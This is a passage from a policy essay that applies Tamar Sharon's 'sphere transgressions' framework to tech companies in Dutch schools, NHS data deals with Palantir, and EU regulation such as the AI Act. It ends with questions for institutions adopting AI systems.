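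Sharon's question about who has authority fits the case better. Amazon rented out computing power, and the study gives no evidence that Amazon influenced lessons. Knewton had much more influence because its software recommended which exercise a child should do next. The company kept the software's workings so secret that Malmberg had trouble explaining the recommendations to schools.

In 2021 Malmberg began replacing Knewton with technology that Sanoma had developed. Kerssens and van Dijck suggest several reasons, including Knewton's secrecy, the EU privacy law that took effect in 2018 and Sanoma's wish to control the data itself. A large publisher could evidently end its dependence on Knewton. Leaving the American cloud companies would be harder, since all the educational web applications in the Netherlands rent computing from Amazon, Google or Microsoft. These applications include Bingel's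 competitor Snappet, which 45% of Dutch primary schools were using in 2021.

### Presence, dependence and adaptation

Sphere Transgression Watch, the website of Sharon's team, covers many more cases in much less detail. It records technology companies' activities in each sphere, so a journalist or policymaker can see which sectors a company has entered and when. Radboud University's launch announcement, *New digital tool reveals spheres of influence of big tech companies*, describes the data as incomplete and invites other researchers to contribute. If the number of entries rises, it may therefore be partly because more people are looking for cases.

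A company's presence in a sphere does not prove that its influence there is illegitimate, so someone still has to examine each case. The team said at the launch that it still wanted to work out how much influence to allow and under what conditions. iHub, the Radboud research centre that hosts the project, writes on its *Sphere Transgression Watch* page that sphere transgressions "may be beneficial". An illegitimate conversion can have good effects, but the website seems to use the term more loosely, for any move by a technology company into a new sector.

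Marthe Stevens's interviews with medical researchers who use Apple's ResearchKit are closer to that kind of examination. In *Sphere transgressions in medical research*, she warns that Sharon's framework could oversimplify by portraying Big Tech as colonizing medicine and researchers as merely receiving what it offers. She describes how the researchers made do with the software as "tactics", a term the French scholar Michel de Certeau used for the ways people work within a system that somebody else controls.

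The term allows for dependence as well as ingenuity. A researcher can find a way round a limitation in ResearchKit, but Apple still controls the software and can change it. Poell and colleagues similarly think that users' habits influence how platforms in general develop, but that operators remain fully in charge of the technology and the business.

Stevens interviewed researchers who were using ResearchKit, so her study provides less evidence about those who tried it and gave up, or who never considered it because their patients did not own iPhones.

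## What the argument implies for governing AI

*Regulating Big Tech expansionism*, by Sharon and the legal scholar Raphaël Gellert (2023), examines the EU's rules for technology companies as they stood that year and argues that they leave three risks largely unaddressed. The public sector may get too little in return for what it contributes, companies may reshape a sector to suit their own interests, and public institutions may come to depend on these companies for basic goods such as health care. If Sharon is right, European law gives little help to a researcher who depends on Apple's software.

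IViR's *Regulating Big Tech expansionism* (2023), the announcement of a lecture Sharon gave in Amsterdam, summarizes why she and Gellert think the gap exists. EU law focuses on personal data, but companies can gain influence without it. The law also focuses on civil and political rights, while social and economic rights may be in more danger. Finally, it aims for fair markets, whereas Sharon and Gellert think health and education need protection from the market and from the logic of digital technology more than they need better competition.

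Critics who want less regulation describe the laws in much the same way. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Continent of Contradictions* (2026) lists the laws' shared objectives as protecting smaller rivals, business users and consumers. That list covers teachers and doctors only as customers.

### What four EU laws protect

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, protects the people whose data an organization uses by requiring the organization to have a legal basis and keep to stated purposes. A hospital can meet every requirement and still give a company access to valuable data for very little, or build its work around software it cannot replace. The GDPR does not apply to truly anonymous data.

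The Digital Markets Act (DMA) protects the rivals and business customers of "gatekeepers", the largest platforms. For instance, it requires Apple to allow other companies' app stores on the iPhone. This does little to limit reshaping, since ten companies competing to sell classroom software could change teaching as much as one. But Sharon and Gellert seem too quick to set competition aside, because a school that can easily switch suppliers has more power over each one. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, requires cloud providers to make switching easier.

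The Digital Services Act (DSA) covers online services such as social networks. *The Brussels Effect, European Regulatory Power and Political Capital*, a 2023 article on EU digital policy, describes the DSA's rules on transparency, hate speech and illegal content. The largest platforms must also assess the risks they pose to society, including risks to public health, so the law reaches somewhat beyond civil and political rights. However, the DSA does not cover software that a hospital buys to rank its patients, because that software is not an online platform.

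Sharon and Gellert wrote before the AI Act was final, and the adopted text addresses some of their criticism. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official guide to the law, explains that "high-risk" uses are those that can seriously endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. These include scoring exams and deciding who gets access to certain essential services, so the Act protects some social and economic goods. It also requires organizations that use a high-risk system to appoint competent people who can override it. If doctors can overrule the software in practice, they still make the decision using their medical expertise.

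Two of the Act's bans resemble Walzer's theory. One prohibits schools and employers from using AI to recognize emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, though the Act permits it in other settings under stricter rules. The other prohibits social scoring, including treating people badly in one context because of data from an unrelated one. But both bans protect individuals and don't limit what a company may gain by moving from one sphere to another.

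The Act does little to settle who should choose a system's aims. It defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use its provider specifies, and a hospital using a high-risk system has to follow the provider's instructions. This makes sense for safety, because somebody has to be responsible for the use they tested. But a system can be safe for a purpose that doctors would not have chosen. The Act also contains no rule for sharing the gains from public data and no limit on how far a public institution may depend on one supplier.

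Most of the protections for high-risk uses of AI do not apply yet. The EU amended the AI Act in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), rules for uses such as exam scoring will apply from December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2028. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the amendment mainly provided more time. The delay resolves neither her complaint that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems nor Sharon and Gellert's complaint that EU law overlooks important risks.

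### Paying twice for medical AI

A public health service pays staff to treat patients and keep records. If a company trains AI on those records, it usually owns the resulting AI product and can sell it back to the health service. Kraaijeveld and Sharon call this "paying twice". They accept that the product might not otherwise exist and may help patients, but point out that the money could have met other health needs.

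The second payment can be fair, because the company contributes engineers and computing power and bears the loss if the product fails. Its fairness depends on whether the price reflects the public's contribution. Critics of the drug industry have long complained that the public pays twice for medicines that began in publicly funded laboratories. Paying twice is therefore more a bad bargain than a sphere transgression, and it would be just as bad if the company had an excellent claim to work in medicine.

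Kraaijeveld and Sharon use Britain's National Health Service (NHS) as their example. They write that early in the pandemic it let Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Palantir use its data to train AI in exchange for data analysis, and that the companies originally held the rights to the models. Their source is a June 2020 report for openDemocracy by Mary Fitzgerald and Cori Crider, who more specifically name Palantir and Faculty, a British AI company, as having such rights. They add that government lawyers said a later amendment to Faculty's contract had fixed the problem. The episode shows how easily a health service in a hurry can sign away something valuable, but it does not show that the NHS ever bought back a model trained on its own patients' records.

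The European Health Data Space could lead to similar exchanges across the EU. It will give researchers and companies access to Europeans' health data for purposes that include training AI. Kraaijeveld and Sharon objected that the regulation did not specify how any of the value would return to health services or citizens. They suggested charging for access, requiring cheaper services or setting other conditions.

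Kraaijeveld and Sharon's criticism still holds under the regulation that the EU adopted in 2025. The national bodies that grant access to data may charge fees, but only in proportion to the cost of making the data available. Users must publish their results within 18 months of finishing their work with the data. A company that earns a billion euros from a model trained this way would owe the public those results and some administrative costs, but no share of the income.

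High fees, though, would exclude charities and small companies, and might leave the data to the large companies that worry Sharon most. Asking for a share of later profits would avoid this problem, because users would pay only if they made a profit.

### Palantir and the cost of leaving

Palantir, an American company known for its work with intelligence and immigration agencies, also moved into health during the pandemic. In *Traveling technology and perverted logics*, Lanzing (2024) warns of poor public returns, dominance and dependence, as Sharon does with other companies. But Lanzing thinks Palantir calls for special vigilance, because its record in security shows how exclusionary politics can distort the use of such technology, and the company may bring the same way of thinking into health. Since her argument rests on what happened in security, it gives the NHS a reason to check whether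 the software leads staff to treat some patients with suspicion, but it does not establish that this has happened.

Linnet Taylor, a scholar of technology governance at Tilburg University, argued in Tech Monitor's *Why can't the NHS quit Palantir* that many companies used the pandemic to present their products as suitable for new fields. Stevens and colleagues note that Taylor and three co-authors adapted Sharon's term to "sector transgressions". Their research covers companies that entered public services in several parts of the world, often under emergency measures and with weaker oversight than usual. The new term is useful because a sector usually has its own regulators and laws. An investigator can ask which of these a company bypassed, and doesn't first have to settle what health or education means to a society.

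In 2023 NHS England hired Palantir to run the Federated Data Platform, which links patient and hospital data, for up to £330 million over seven years. The contract had a break clause for early 2027, and in June 2026 the government was reviewing the contract under growing pressure to use it, according to BNN Bloomberg's *UK reviewing Palantir's NHS contract amid pressure to use break clause* (2026). The review concluded that replacing Palantir within four months would be too disruptive, according to a Financial Times report cited in Novara Media's *UK Government to Extend Palantir's NHS Contract by Two Years* (2026). *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now* (Stan, 2026) reports that a health minister, James Frith, told MPs in November that the contract would run until 2029, and that he said "We must avoid over-dependence."

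This is good evidence for the risk of dependence. The government had a legal right to leave, and MPs and medical unions were urging it to, but it decided it could not leave in time. However, a large software contract with any company, including a small British firm, might produce the same result. Cost of Living, a blog on health and society, counted at least 101 contracts that one NHS body had given to private companies in a year.

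These reports also don't show that Palantir decides how doctors treat patients. An institution can depend on a company's tool without giving the company authority over its work, but that dependence will make it harder to refuse if the company later wants a say. Frith said the next tender would focus on open standards and on working across systems. Such conditions would have been more useful early in the pandemic, when the NHS first brought Palantir in.

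### Questions to ask before adopting an AI system

Sharon's argument supports setting conditions before a company enters a sphere, but she has not drawn up a complete list. Her concerns suggest four questions that a hospital, school or ministry could ask about an AI system: who sets its purpose, whose expertise settles disagreements about it, who can refuse it or stop using it, and who shares the gains.

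In *Where Technology Leads, the Problems Follow*, Siffels and Sharon (2024) discuss the Dutch contact-tracing app. They argue that a start-up does little harm by inventing something and then looking for a problem it might solve, but that a government doing the same can cause harm, because public policy needs careful reflection and a wide range of views. A ministry buying AI should therefore be able to describe the problem it already had when a company offered it a model.

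Expertise matters most when a system seems to work well. Kraaijeveld and Sharon discuss a Google language model for medical conversations that can appear empathetic. They worry that such tools will leave behind people with poor reading or digital skills. Engineers who test the model on fluent users could easily miss this problem, but a doctor in a poor district would probably notice it. The contract should specify who judges whether the model is good enough and what happens when staff reject its advice.

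The right to refuse has to cover patients and pupils as well as the institutions that serve them. Taylor (2021), in *Public Actors Without Public Values*, argues that many people can no longer avoid dealing with technology companies, so we may need to hold these companies to the same standards as the public sector. For an AI system, this could mean giving people reasons for decisions and letting them appeal to a person with the power to change those decisions.

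The gains include money, the improved model and knowledge of how well it works. A health service could ask for a lower price, a share of profits or the right to keep using what its data helped to build.

If a school district buys an AI tutor, different theories lead to different conditions on its use. Someone concerned with privacy would stop the company from using pupils' conversations for anything except tutoring. Zuboff would ban the secret extraction of data for profit. Van Dijck's work suggests building public alternatives and making sure the tutor does not tie the school to one company's laptops, logins and cloud. Sharon's argument implies that teachers should also decide what the tutor is for and be able to overrule it.

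A district could adopt all of these conditions, but they sometimes conflict. For example, a health service might want to train its own model on millions of patient records. Privacy theory gives a strong reason for caution even if no company is involved, while Sharon's argument gives a much weaker one, provided that the health service controls the model and patients benefit.

### An AI that prescribes medicine

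Suppose a state lets a company's AI prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit. The AI can choose only from a short list of skin treatments. Physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, then check only a sample. This example is not Sharon's, so applying the four questions to it extends her argument.

The state has approved a narrow purpose, and patients can still see a doctor if they prefer. It is harder to settle whose expertise should decide, because a licence to prescribe normally depends on medical training. Giving this power to a technology company could therefore look like a clear sphere transgression, but the first 100 cases can test whether the AI makes sound medical decisions. The AI's role would be justified by a medical standard if the state relaxed the review only when physicians rarely had to correct the AI. Reaching the hundredth patient would not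 be enough, because it would show only that people used the service.

The gains depend on terms such as the price of a consultation and who may use the results of the first cases. Those results would be valuable to other states, and the state could reasonably make publishing them a condition of approval.

### Famous problems in mathematics

Mathematics offers a case that does not involve personal data. AI companies might compete to have their models solve famous open problems, and measure progress in the subject by the number solved. A mathematician could object that a proof matters mainly for the understanding it brings, and that such a race may produce little understanding.

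This is not one of Sharon's own examples either, but it closely fits her concern about reshaping. A privacy theorist would find no personal data to protect, and Zuboff would find no human behaviour for the companies to predict. Sharon would ask who decides what counts as success in mathematics. If universities and funders began to reward solved problems because AI companies publicize them, the companies would have gained influence over the aims of the field.

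However, a correct proof is a mathematical achievement whoever produces it. A company that proves an important theorem has met at least one of the subject's own standards, so its standing in mathematics does not come only from its skill with computers. Mathematicians also still run the journals and hiring committees, and they can keep rewarding explanation. The mathematician's objection would be more a warning about a possible transgression than proof that one has occurred.

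### Crossings that do good

Mathematicians who object to the race also have a stake in how people value their work. Doctors and teachers have similar interests, so protecting a sphere can end up protecting the income and status of the people who already work in it. Walzer's theory answers this concern, at least for medicine, where the standard is patients' need, not physicians' convenience. If people wait months to see a dermatologist, that is a reason to let an AI prescribe acne treatments. Sharon's argument would justify keeping care subject to medical judgement, but not reserving every task for doctors.

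Pietro Ortolani, whose work Stevens and colleagues summarize, points out that technology companies have entered the sphere of law with platforms for settling disputes online, but that legal expertise and values have also entered the companies. He calls this second movement "counter-transgression" and gives the example of the Oversight Board, which Facebook set up to review its decisions about what people may post. He therefore asks whether transgressions can have good effects.

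Facebook's Oversight Board is a mixed example of a company borrowing from the law. Its decisions on individual posts bind the company, but its recommendations on general policy do not. Facebook has borrowed a court's independence for some decisions while keeping control of the rules. In Walzer's terms, it would be odd to call the board a transgression merely because lawyers work there, since making a powerful company explain its decisions does not dominate another sphere. The same four questions would help distinguish useful imports from harmful ones in either direction.

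Sharon's argument is much less useful for addressing unsafe AI. A company could stay within its own sphere and still release a model that helps criminals write malicious software. Preventing this requires testing and safety rules, largely regardless of whether the company has also gained influence over schools. The AI Act's obligations for the most capable general-purpose models are more relevant.

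The argument is also weak on concentration within the digital sphere. Walzer chose to fight dominance and was willing to tolerate some monopoly of a single good. That choice is hard to maintain for AI, because if only three companies can supply the most capable models, a hospital that uses its right to leave one of them will have to choose between the other two.
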